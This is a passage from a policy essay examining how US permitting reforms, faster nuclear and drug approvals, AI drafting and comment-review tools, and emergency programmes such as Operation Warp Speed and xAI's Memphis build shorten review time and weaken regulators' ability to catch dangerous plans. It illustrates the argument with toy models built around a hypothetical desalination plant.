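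An agency can meet a deadline by reducing the time files spend waiting or by reading them less carefully, probably depending on its staffing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress must provide enough money to restore agencies' capacity if it wants them to do permitting well. An agency with more staff could cut a two-year review to one without reading any less, but if applications increased and staffing did not, it would have to read less of each.

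LegiList reports that the act also lengthens the terms of permits to discharge waste water, which the desalination plant would need for its brine. Regulators review a running plant when its permit comes up for renewal, and this may be their best chance to catch slow damage to seagrass. A longer term delays that review without speeding up construction.

One part of the act concerns the grid, where the restart fault would cause damage. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) has a section on speeding up the queues for connecting generators and another on collecting data about large computing loads. Neither section would cover the desalination plant's pumps, because the plant is neither a generator nor a data centre.

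### The dispute over "project certainty"

The most disputed part of the act, which its sponsors called "Project Certainty", limits an agency's power to change or revoke a permit it has issued. Its main provision, section 1401, covers federal permits for projects with a non-federal owner, which would include the city's water utility.

Renewable energy companies and Democrats who supported the act wanted protection from the obstacles that the Trump administration had put in their way, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026). The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) argues that political abuse of permits threatens all infrastructure, because nobody will invest in a project that the next government can cancel. Another supporter, C2ES Action, commissioned economic modelling and concluded that the act would lower electricity prices and cut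 carbon emissions from power generation.

The same protection covers every other kind of project, and it keeps permits from being reopened for good reasons as well as bad ones. Bookbinder argued that the September draft would permanently fix the terms of a project's federal permits, whatever happened afterwards. In its *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), Earthjustice credits the draft with much-needed improvements to the electricity grid, but objects that it would "freeze federal analysis in time" and stop agencies from responding to new science.

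That objection is the serious one for anyone relying on delay as a safeguard. Evidence about a new design often comes after approval, from digging the foundations, testing the equipment, observing another operator's plant or, as at San Onofre, running the new equipment. A law that fixes a permit's terms on the day of approval makes that evidence less useful.

The text that became law is less strict than the draft. It bars an agency from changing or revoking a permit in a way that would interfere with building the project or running it at normal capacity, with several exceptions. A court can order a change, and an agency can act to prevent certain harms, to which the November revision added harm to human health and the environment. The revision also exempted anything an agency does "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation".

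If judges read that last exception broadly, it removes most of the restriction, since agencies nearly always act under some law or regulation. Arnold & Porter's lawyers read it fairly broadly in a memo for C2ES Action. They say it covers agencies adopting and applying general rules, and that routine inspections and most penalties would not count as changing a permit anyway. Earthjustice doubts that courts will go that far, since judges tend to avoid reading one vague phrase in a way that makes all the narrower exceptions pointless. It expects years of litigation before the exception's meaning is settled.

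Patrick Parenteau, a retired law professor, was harsher after the signing, calling the act the biggest rollback of environmental law in 55 years of work in the field in an interview for Living on Earth's *Good, Bad or Ugly* (2026). Parenteau also said that neither a later administration nor the courts could overturn the permits. That overstates the restriction, because section 1401 has an exception for court orders. But a court can only issue an order if someone brings a case, and the act makes NEPA cases harder to bring.

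The exception for preventing harm would be hard to use for either of the desalination plant's dangers. The harm must be "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate", in the wording Earthjustice quotes, and the agency's response must be narrowly tailored to it. The restart fault could cause a blackout at any time or not for years. A regulator would call that immediate, but the utility's lawyers would say that nothing had happened yet. The exception would be even harder to use for seagrass damage, which is gradual. Earthjustice makes the same point about projects that raise the risk of cancer.

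Even if both sides are partly right about the wording, an agency would still be slower to act. Before the reform, an official who learned of a fault had to decide whether it was serious. Now the official also needs a legal opinion on whether the agency may respond, and a cautious lawyer might advise waiting until another agency has tested the point in court. This delay adds to the stopping time in the timing condition, even if the agency eventually wins.

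A developer can claim the section's protection only once the project has every federal permit it needs, according to the ENR and EPW Democrats, so agencies keep their usual freedom until then. The restriction also binds only federal agencies, so the lenders and the grid company can still stop the desalination plant.

### Nuclear reactors

Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, compared with the 46 months the Vogtle licences took. To enforce the limit, the order called for caps on the hourly fees the agency charges applicants, so a slow review would cost the agency money.

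The NRC has shown that it can work at roughly this speed. It finished its safety evaluation for TerraPower's reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application, instead of the 27 it had planned. The commissioners granted the construction permit in March 2026, but NRC staff will still review the finished design before the reactor can operate.

The order also cut scrutiny directly by telling the NRC to reduce the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum that the law requires, and to focus the committee on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The boron problem in NuScale's reactor would probably have qualified, because the layout was new. But somebody has to recognise an issue as novel before sending it to the committee, and the NRC's staff might well have classed this one as familiar because they already knew about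 boron dilution in ordinary reactors. The committee pressed the question almost three years into the review. Under an 18-month limit, the decision would already have been made by then, although a committee working to a shorter schedule might have asked sooner.

The order also narrows the NRC's review of designs that the Energy Department or the Defense Department has already tested and shown to work safely. For these designs, the NRC is to review only the risks that come from using them in new ways. This could improve the evidence while saving time. The risk is that no one checks for faults outside the scope of the earlier tests. For example, running a test reactor for a few months provides little evidence of how its steam tubes will wear over ten years.

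Some of the tests will come from an Energy Department pilot programme, in which companies build test reactors under the department's authority and do not need an NRC licence. Outsiders have fewer formal ways to examine these projects. The U.S. Senate's substitute text would require public announcements when the department takes certain actions on nuclear facilities, which suggests that senators saw a gap.

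Contested hearings are getting shorter too. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that sorts them into standard, focused and expedited tracks. According to Newsroom America, the rule aims to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. These hearings used to take a year or more, so the rule saves much less time than the 18-month limit does. Its effect on safety depends on who assigns cases to the expedited track, since an objection can look simple because nobody has understood it yet.

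Congress has also been changing nuclear law. Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, describes six bills that a House committee approved unanimously in September, covering matters such as hearings, independent technical review and NRC staffing. Within days of that article, senators had added several nuclear bills to the permitting act, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement in Support of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. Finan supports faster licensing but thinks the reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence.

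The NRC maintains that its safety standards are unchanged. The legal test is still whether there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection, and an executive order could not have altered it. But reviewers may not apply the test as well if they have 18 months instead of 46. They could approve a design that fails it because they did not get to the part that fails. Their reviews could also be just as good, if most of the 28 months saved would have been spent waiting.

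### Drugs

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which mostly reduce the time it spends reading applications. They are for drugs that serve goals such as responding to a health crisis or moving manufacturing to the United States. The FDA aims to decide on these drugs in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The company must submit its manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application, and a team from across the agency then discusses the drug at a one-day meeting.

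Part of the time is therefore saved by doing work earlier, and a meeting of all the specialists could well catch a problem that each would have missed alone. The clinical trials take as long as before, but reviewers have less time to reconsider and to ask repeated rounds of questions, as Frances Kelsey did about thalidomide.

The drugs approved quickly in the past were probably the easy cases, so their record is a poor guide to the vouchers, which go to drugs important to national policy and could easily speed up a difficult case. The studies of drugs approved just before a deadline are more worrying, because a two-month target puts nearly the whole review close to a deadline.

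The other change reduces the trial evidence the FDA expects. The agency traditionally expected two main trials, although since 1997 Congress had allowed it to accept one with supporting evidence. In early 2026 its leaders announced that one would be the default. The second trial was mainly meant to confirm that a drug works, but it also exposes more patients to the drug while doctors monitor them.

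Suppose each main trial gives the drug to 1,500 people. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, two trials have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, and a single trial has a 78 per cent chance. For a side effect that strikes one in 10,000, the chance falls from 26 per cent with two trials to 14 per cent with one. Reviewers cannot make up for this by reading faster or more carefully, because a side effect that did not occur in the trial is not in the data. A company could instead run one trial with 3,000 people, which might still be cheaper than running two.

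### The reforms compared

| Reform | Before | After | What it mainly cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 deadlines | Median impact statement of 2.2 years in 2024, with some far slower | Two years, with extensions | Time, mostly in slow reviews |
| *Seven County* ruling | Courts could demand a wider study | Courts mostly accept the agency's choice of scope | Scrutiny |
| Permitting act: lawsuits | Up to six years to sue, and courts could cancel the approval | 150 days, commenters only, and the project continues | Stopping power |
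| Permitting act: issued permits | Agencies could reopen a permit under ordinary law | Only under listed exceptions of disputed breadth | Stopping power |
| Executive Order 14300 | 46 months for the Vogtle licences | 18 months | Time, and some scrutiny |
| NRC hearing rule | A year or more | About a year, or six months for simple cases | Time |
| FDA vouchers | Ten to twelve months | One to two months | Time for reading |
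| One main trial for drugs | Usually two | One, with supporting evidence | Scrutiny |

The toy model gives a rough idea of how much these reforms could weaken the safeguard. The figures below are illustrative and do not estimate the risk of any real reactor or drug. They are based on the earlier five-year project, with the same coverage and detection rate, but with the lead time shortened by the full time each reform saves. This exaggerates the effect when approvals overlap with other work.

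| Change to the five-year project | Lead time in months | Stopping time in months | Chance of stopping a dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 | 0.73 |
| Impact statement takes 2 years instead of 2.2 | 57.6 | 12 | 0.72 |
| Drug decision takes 2 months instead of 12 | 50 | 12 | 0.68 |
| Reactor decision takes 18 months instead of 46 | 32 | 12 | 0.51 |
| Legal dispute adds a year to stopping | 60 | 24 | 0.67 |
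| 18-month decision and legal dispute | 32 | 24 | 0.26 |

The environmental deadline barely changes the result for a typical project. The 18-month reactor limit removes almost a third of the protection unless reviewers find dangers 2.4 times as fast as before. That could be possible with enough staff, since much of the Vogtle timetable was spent waiting.

The added legal dispute subtracts only 6 percentage points when the project is slow but 25 when it is fast, because a year is most of the time that remains. Congress, the White House and the agencies adopted these reforms separately. Someone who checked each reform against the old timetable could conclude that each was fairly harmless and miss their combined effect on a project subject to several of them.

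Weakening the power to stop a project matters more when a danger appears late. Suppose a danger becomes visible only in month 30, after the last permit has arrived and builders have started digging. Under the old rules, the five-year project has 18 useful months left and a 0.47 chance of being stopped in time. If limits on changing permits block half of the attempts to stop it, that chance falls to 0.24, even though the project still takes five years.

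## How AI tools and emergency programmes change the timetable

Projects can also speed up without a change in the law. Applicants and officials can use AI to write and read the paperwork, and in an emergency a government or a rich company can pay to run several steps at once. This weakens the safeguard more if the time saved would have been spent examining the plan than if it would have been spent waiting.

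### AI tools for writing applications

In March 2026 the US Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from Everstar, had produced a 208-page document in the style of a nuclear licence application in one day. A team of people usually needs four to six weeks. The tool converted an existing safety analysis for a gas-cooled reactor into the format that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects.

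According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), the test covered one chapter, and an expert who read the result considered it about as good as a first draft. Gordian had some trouble distinguishing the reactor's safety limits from its normal operating ranges. That could be a serious error, because an engineer who confused the two would misjudge how much margin the reactor has.

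Applicants do this writing before any official sees the plan, so speeding it up removes no official review. But engineers who spend weeks copying figures between documents sometimes notice that two figures disagree. Gordian also flagged missing and inconsistent information, and it may well be better at that than a tired engineer. It drew its technical content from documents the project team supplied, though, so a hazard missing from the safety analysis would probably be missing from the application too.

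Environmental reviews are getting similar tools. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues) tested three AI agents on 102 tasks, each requiring them to write part of an environmental impact statement. The agents took an average of 8 to 14 minutes per draft. AI judges gave the best agent 4.54 out of 5 for clarity but only 3.47 for accuracy. This gap matters because reviewers are more likely to trust a wrong figure in a well-written draft than in a muddled one. The agents ran on 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better.

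OpenAI (2026), which helped to run the test, reports that participating experts estimated the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 per cent of drafting time. The saving is presumably so modest because people still have to check and correct the drafts. OpenAI nevertheless expects average approval times for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall from months to weeks. A 15 per cent cut in drafting time would be far too small to achieve that, so the forecast depends on much better tools or much less checking.

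The test also gave the agents references and detailed instructions for the contents of each section. OpenAI warns that models may not flag incomplete or outdated source material unless told to. For the desalination plant, the instructions would cover fish larvae and salty waste water, and an agent could follow them perfectly without requesting the restart logic.

### Tools that cut waiting and tools that cut reading

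A search tool mostly reduces waiting time. SearchNEPA gives federal reviewers access to more than 140,000 documents from past environmental reviews, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). The Energy Department laboratory developed it as part of a set of tools called PermitAI. Finding an old study in a minute instead of a week doesn't make a review less thorough, and the reviewer may read a study that would otherwise have stayed in an archive.

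The British government is testing an AI tool that could free planning officers for harder cases. It looks up the policies and constraints that apply to small applications, such as house extensions, and an officer still makes the decision. The aim is to cut these decisions from eight weeks to four, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026), a post from the housing ministry's digital team. Small applications make up about 70 per cent of an officer's workload. A dangerous plan could get more review than it does now if officers spend the time they save on large projects, but not if councils cut staff instead.

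Tools that summarise documents carry more risk because they replace reading. In a Cambridge trial, a tool called PlanAI summarised the responses to three planning consultations in 16 minutes, compared with 18.5 hours by hand, according to MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026). After further pilots, MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) concluded that PlanAI works best alongside quality checks and professional oversight, which use up some of the time saved.

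A summary of public comments is most likely to leave out the letter that resembles no other. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) tested CommentNEPA, the PermitAI tool for public comments, in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*. They used 1,616 letters from four federal reviews, in which human experts had already sorted the concerns into categories. When the experts had put a letter in a given category, CommentNEPA did the same only about half the time. This is a baseline, because the test left out the expert feedback that the tool is designed to use. The experts also varied in how they sorted concerns. The tool records each step so that people can check it, but someone has to spend time doing so.

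The categories are a deeper problem for the desalination plant. Experts usually draw them up in advance, with names such as "terrestrial ecology" and "cultural resources". A retired engineer's letter about pumps restarting after a voltage sag would fit none of them, and could end up under "energy use" with complaints about the electricity bill. A human reader could also misfile it, but might instead phone the engineer.

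FDA reviewers have used an AI tool called Elsa since June 2025 for work such as summarising reports of side effects. The agency's commissioner said one reviewer's two-to-three-day task now took six minutes, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule* (2025). But three employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that do not exist or misrepresented real ones, as Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* reports. One of them said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The FDA has since released newer versions, which may make fewer such errors, but the warning applies to any tool an agency adopts because its reviewers are short of time, as those handling the FDA's new priority vouchers will be.

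Nobody has published good evidence of how much faster AI has made nuclear reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports the view of the NRC's chief data officer, and *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) projects a cut of 65 per cent from one proposed system. The NRC has certainly become quicker. Its *Licensing efficiencies* lists several reviews that finished ahead of schedule, including one for the Hermes 1 test reactor that took 18 months instead of 21. But the commissioners approved that reactor in December 2023, when the agency was making little use of AI tools, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

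### AI-written objections

Opponents of a project also use AI. A British service called Objector charges £45 to scan a planning application and write objections to it, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Peters reports in *Drowning in AI tide* that one AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. According to Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, one Midlands resident sent more than 500 emails about a housing application, including an error-filled 160-page critique of the developer's 35-page transport statement.

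Councils have to consider AI-generated objections, which lengthens the process. Any official record would count the added months as review time, because officers are reading the objections. But *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, from PAS, a service that advises English councils, reports that some of these objections cite policies or court cases that do not exist. Officers learn nothing about the plan by searching for them.

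The same tools could also help by raising coverage. A resident who can't afford a consultant might ask an AI what could go wrong with a desalination plant, and the AI might well mention the grid. But Objector looks for breaches of planning policy, and no planning policy covers restart settings.

A useful warning also has to reach someone who understands it. If it arrives among 1,588 objections, officers will probably use a summarising tool, and Raab and colleagues found that the comment-processing tool CommentNEPA picked out a smaller share of the relevant sentences in longer letters. The new US permitting act gives opponents another reason to write long letters. They can sue only over issues they raised during the comment period, so a careful lawyer would now have an AI list every conceivable objection.

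### More plans and the same reviewers

AI can also increase the number of plans. Raab and colleagues say that environmental reviewers already face a growing volume of projects and comments. An engineering firm that used to submit five designs a year could submit fifty, but an agency needs years to train a good reviewer.

The earlier toy model can include this with one change. If there are *n* times as many plans, and the same reviewers divide their attention equally, the detection rate for each plan falls from *r* to *r*/*n*:

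*P* = *c* × (1 − exp(−(*r*/*n*) × (*T* − *S*)))

Suppose an agency normally has 100 five-year projects under review and 10 of them are dangerous. The other values are the same as in the original five-year project.

| Plans under review | Dangerous plans | Chance of stopping each one | Stopped | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.73 | 7 | 3 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.56 | 11 | 9 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.30 | 15 | 35 |
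| 1,000 | 100 | 0.17 | 17 | 83 |

With ten times as many plans, about thirty times as many dangerous ones would get through, even though every project would still take five years. The agency would also stop more than twice as many dangerous plans as before, so anyone judging it by that number would think it was doing better.

AI tools for reviewers would offset some of this. To bring the chance of stopping a dangerous plan back to 0.73 with 1,000 plans, reviewers would have to work ten times as fast without missing more. PlanAI summarised about 70 times as fast as people, but summarising is only part of the job. If it takes up half of a reviewer's hours, a tool that did it instantly would only double the number of plans each reviewer could handle, raising the chance from 0.17 to 0.30. The 15 per cent saving in drafting time would let the same staff draft for only about 18 per cent more projects.

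An agency could instead keep its reviews as thorough as before and let the other plans wait. That would protect people but create a very long queue, which agencies with statutory deadlines couldn't sustain. An agency could also concentrate on the plans that look riskiest, which would help it catch a dangerous plan for a chemical works, but not one for a water plant with an ordinary-looking controller. The best case is probably a thousand applications that are mostly copies of a few designs. The agency could then review each design thoroughly once, as long as its reviewers knew which applications were copies.

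### Approvals and the pace of AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that AI "time horizons" on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The best public models had reached about 27 hours.

If that pace held, the time horizon would double 15 times during a 54-month approval, between six and seven times during a 24-month approval, and five times within the NRC's new 18-month limit. Fifteen doublings would multiply the time horizon by almost 33,000, from 27 hours to more than 400 years of full-time work. That figure is no use as a forecast, because nobody knows how to set or mark such a task. Reviewing a power grid study is also not a software task, and a model that succeeds half the time is not good enough for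 a safety check. But even if progress were several times slower, the AI that designed a plant would be badly out of date by the time the plant was approved.

Repeated AI checks could make queue time useful. Suppose the desalination application waits for 36 months, and the grid company has the newest AI check it again every six months. If each check had an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the restart fault, six checks would have a 74 per cent chance of finding it. Rerunning the same model would help much less, because it would tend to miss the same things each time. Newer models should be more capable, though they may share some blind spots with the AI that produced the design.

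Such checks would cost very little, but the utility and the grid company don't currently meet two requirements for them. The utility would have to hand over the whole design, since even an excellent model can't examine restart logic it hasn't been given. Somebody would also have to run the checks before month 48, while the five-year project can still be stopped in time.

Fast progress also makes rules go out of date. Rulemaking on NuScale's reactor took 29 months, during which the company moved on to a more powerful version. That is long enough for about eight doublings at METR's pace. If a national standard for restart settings took as long, it would be based on controllers from two years earlier, and new AI-designed controllers might meet it while destabilising the grid in some other way.

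The utility may also want to change its own plan. After two years in the queue, it could ask a newer AI for a design and get one that uses 10 per cent less electricity. If changing the design restarts the application, the utility will be tempted to keep the worse one. If officials review only the parts that changed, they may miss how the new parts interact with the old ones. Pumps and concrete will probably change slowly, but the utility can replace the control software, which contains the fault, at any time.

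### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. It is the best-known case of an emergency programme that saved years while keeping most of the safety testing. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use nine months later, in December, compared with the six to ten years that drugs commonly take.

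Much of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time. Moderna began its phase 3 trial in July, while its phase 2 trial was still running. The government paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It would have thrown away the doses of any vaccine that failed, so it was risking money, not patients, to save time.

The main trials were larger than usual. Moderna's had about 30,000 participants and Pfizer-BioNTech's had about 44,000, roughly half of whom got the vaccine in each trial. Pfizer and BioNTech funded their vaccine's development without Warp Speed's money. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, a trial that vaccinates 15,000 people has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one case, compared with 26 per cent for a trial that gives a drug to 3,000. The virus was also spreading so fast that researchers needed only a few months to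 see a clear difference between the vaccinated and placebo groups, which no amount of money could have made possible for a vaccine against a rare disease.

The programme could not shorten the time that slow side effects take to appear. For emergency use, the FDA asked for at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants. It waited for longer follow-up before granting full approval, which came in August 2021 for Pfizer's vaccine and January 2022 for Moderna's. By then, doctors had found that both vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men, a risk they recognised only after millions of people had been vaccinated. The government also shielded the makers from most lawsuits under an existing law, which weakened one deterrent.

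Paying early created pressure to approve dams, but it did not always do so with vaccines. The US government agreed to pay up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine, but the company never applied for US emergency authorisation and said in late 2022 that it would no longer seek approval there. Americans had other vaccines by then, so they lost little. Officials who back several designs may find it easier to do without one of them.

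### The Memphis data centre

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. By the company's account, this took 122 days. The site began with 100,000 AI chips, and a project of that size would normally take years.

xAI saved much of the time by avoiding slow steps altogether. It moved into an empty appliance factory, so it did not have to put up a building. It had just raised billions of dollars from investors and did not need a project loan, with its independent engineer. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a bigger connection or for large turbines from a factory.

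The turbines caused a dispute because they emit nitrogen oxides and other pollutants, and xAI ran them for about a year without an air permit. The county health department said portable turbines did not need one if they stayed for less than a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, argued that the exemption did not cover this type of turbine, and counted as many as 35 at the site in aerial photographs. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines.

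The county said xAI did not need the permit, while the law centre said xAI had skipped a required step. Either way, people living nearby had been breathing the exhaust for months before any regulator finished reviewing it. In Operation Warp Speed, by contrast, the regulator saw the trial results before the public got the vaccine.

xAI did deal with a danger to its own operations, installing large batteries to smooth out the rapid swings in the data centre's power demand. Unstable power would have interrupted its own work, so it had every reason to fix that quickly. The exhaust mostly affected other people.

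A city facing a drought could build the desalination plant in either of these ways. It could order the transformer and clear the site while the grid company was still studying the design, at the risk of losing the money. A two-year project run this way could still be safer than the ordinary five-year one if reviewers worked without a break. Or the city could put the pumps in an old factory, run them on rented generators, and connect them to the grid later as a change to an existing site. It would have water sooner, but the grid company might not learn about the restart logic until the night of the storm.

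## What delay costs, and whether deliberate holds would work better

People go short of water while a desalination plant waits for permits and a transformer. The last premise of the argument for relying on slow projects is that the delays prevent more harm than they cause. Economists have studied this trade-off most closely for drugs, where people can die from a dangerous medicine or from waiting too long for a good one.

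### Drugs that arrived late

After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 cost-benefit study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021). Useless drugs, which Congress wanted to keep off the market, made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

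Other economists, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, soon disputed Peltzman's study. Even Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, who wanted to end mandatory approval, thought it had weak points. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline, which had begun months before the law took effect and had a parallel abroad, though he did find that new drugs fell by 54 per cent relative to Britain. He also measured a drug's value by its sales, although worthless patent medicines once sold well.

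Gieringer instead estimated how many deaths delay could cause. Based on death statistics and the opinions of medical experts, he judged that new drugs had cut annual deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 Americans between 1950 and 1977. If each of those drugs had arrived a year later, 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died in each decade. These are rough guesses about the effect of a one-year delay, and they don't measure how many deaths the 1962 law caused, since most of the drugs predate it.

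By comparison, Gieringer thought that thalidomide would have harmed another 10,000 to 19,000 people if the FDA had approved it. Preventing that much harm is very valuable, but as many people could die during a long delay to one very good drug. The public also hears much more about the victims of a bad drug, because nobody can name the people who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner.

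The deadlines that Congress introduced for FDA drug reviews in 1992 got useful drugs to patients sooner, but drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every later safety withdrawal to the reform and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. But the figure leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning.

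In 2026 Philipson estimated that cutting a year from the FDA's process would be worth more than $10 trillion, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*. How much this would reduce safety would depend on whether the year was cut from queues or from trials.

Delay does the most harm in an emergency. Mulligan estimates that holding back the COVID-19 vaccines for six months would have cost the United States about $1 trillion. Deaths account for less than half of that, and most of the rest is lost work and schooling. While waiting for vaccines, people also turned to substitutes that no regulator had checked, such as closing schools and skipping medical appointments. Similarly, a city waiting for a desalination plant might overpump its old wells without anyone reviewing that plan.

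### How cautious a regulator should be

A regulator can make two mistakes with a drug: approving one that does not work or rejecting one that does. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how to balance them for 25 deadly diseases. In simplified notation, they chose the trial that minimises

½ × *h* × (*N*α + *m*) + ½ × *sN* × (β + γ*m*)

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease and *m* is the number who get the drug in the trial. The harm to each patient from side effects is *h*, and the severity of the disease is *s*, on a scale where death is 1. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is β. The halves reflect an even chance that the drug works. The term γ*m* is the harm from delay, because each extra patient in the trial postpones an effective drug for everyone else.

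Regulators conventionally set α, the chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, at 2.5 per cent. For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, the value that minimises expected harm is 27.9 per cent, because most patients will die soon without a new treatment. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, it is 1.2 per cent. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version, gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent. By the 2015 formula, a conventional pancreatic cancer trial with a 90 per cent chance of recognising an effective drug causes nearly twice as much expected harm as the best trial.

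So a city about to run out of water should accept more risk than one that wants cheaper water. But a cancer patient takes a risk for their own benefit, while a blackout would harm people who never drink the plant's water. The calculation also uses the same side-effect figure, 0.07, for every drug, and nobody could confidently choose such a figure for an AI-generated plan whose worst effect is unknown.

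The toy model can show how much delay is worth its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month of waiting costs the city $2 million, that the plan has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous plant would certainly cause a $2 billion blackout. With the original coverage, detection rate and stopping time, the best lead time is about 40 months. In a five-year project, the last 20 months would cost $40 million but prevent only about $25 million of expected harm. If coverage is only 0.1, extra delay is never worth its cost, because even the most useful month prevents less than $1 million of expected harm.

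### Harm that cannot be undone

A city that delays a plant can still build it later, but seagrass lost to the plant may never grow back. Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this difference gives waiting a value of its own, even for someone who isn't risk-averse. The economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. According to the OECD, the argument requires that there be uncertainty, that the choice be irreversible, and that the decision-maker be able to learn more before choosing.

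Suppose the plant is worth $100 million to the city if it builds now and $80 million if it builds in two years. Suppose also that the plant's salty waste water has a 20 per cent chance of permanently destroying seagrass worth $300 million. During the two years, the city could pump salty water over a small enclosed patch of seagrass and see whether it survives.

| Choice | Waste water harmless (80%) | Waste water destructive (20%) | Expected value |
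|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $100 million | −$200 million | $40 million |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | $80 million | −$220 million | $20 million |
| Wait and find out | $80 million | $0, because the city does not build | $64 million |

Waiting is worth $24 million more than building now if the test gives a reliable answer. If nobody runs the test, waiting costs the city $20 million without reducing the risk. The $44 million difference is the value of the information, which economists call quasi-option value.

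An imperfect test could still be worthwhile. If it detects destructive waste water with probability *q* and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 20 + 44*q* million dollars, which is more than building now only if *q* is above about 45 per cent. A two-year queue during which officials study fish larvae but not seagrass would have a detection probability well below that.

The argument also weakens if the damage is reversible. If the seagrass would grow back and the loss were only $30 million, building now would be worth $94 million, more than the city could get by waiting. Waiting can also do permanent harm, as when a patient dies before a drug becomes available. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to find out more before acting, but it doesn't justify every delay.

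### Waiting periods designed for review

Some waiting periods exist to let someone examine a plan before it goes ahead. They differ in who gets the information and what those people can do with it.

| Waiting period | Who is notified | What they receive | What they can stop | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before a first human drug trial | FDA | Animal results, manufacturing details and the trial plan | The trial | The trial can start once an ethics board agrees |
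| 120 days before a US vote on a development-bank project | The bank's board, affected people and local groups | An environmental assessment; the public may get a summary | The US vote in favour | The US may vote for the project |
| Engineering hold point | A named inspector | The work itself and its test records | The next stage of work | Work stays stopped |

The FDA's 30-day review is a small part of the time before a trial. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a US health department plan to speed up early drug research, reports that companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA to submitting the application. Ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can then add as much as 13 months. The department blames some of the early delay on companies that misunderstand what the FDA wants and produce data it doesn't need. The government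 could remove much of this time without changing the 30-day review.

The FDA launched a pilot programme in September 2026 that tries to do that (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Research institutions will help companies prepare and check their applications, which the companies will submit in parts. The 30-day clock will start only when the last part arrives (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), so FDA staff could spend longer on the early parts even if the whole process gets shorter. But an institution that helped write an application may not notice what is missing from it.

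The 120-day rule reaches many more people but gives them much less power. Congress passed it in 1989, according to the Bank Information Center, which campaigns for people affected by development projects. It covers projects likely to have a significant effect on the environment. The borrower or the bank must give the bank's board an environmental study at least 120 days before the vote, and share the study or a summary with affected people and local groups, according to PolicyRisk's *Assessment of environmental impact of proposed multilateral development bank actions*.

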